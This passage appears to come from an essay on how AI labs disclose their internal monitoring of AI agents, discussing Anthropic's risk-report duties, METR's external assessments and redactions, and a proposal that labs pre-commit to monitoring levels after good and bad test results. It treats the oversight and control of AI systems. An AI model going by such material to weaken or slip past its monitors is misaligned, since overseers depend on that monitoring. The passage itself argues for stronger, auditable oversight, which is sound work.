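Anthropic's policy does require some of this information. In each risk report, the company must describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous report and review certain decisions to use new models internally. But Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy, and it need not publish how often its monitors ran or what they missed.

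Outside reviewers can sometimes see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. But the assessment covered only one month, which is too short to compare monitoring before and after a series of good results.

Reviewers may also be unable to publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate when the evidence describes research methods, but it seems less likely to apply to review rates, which a lab could publish as percentages without revealing how it trains its models.

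A lab could also record in advance how much monitoring it would do after a good test result and after a bad one. If it later did less monitoring than it had planned for a good result, an auditor could ask what else had changed. If a lab planned the same monitoring in both cases and kept to it, that would be the first direct evidence that a good result had not made it less careful.
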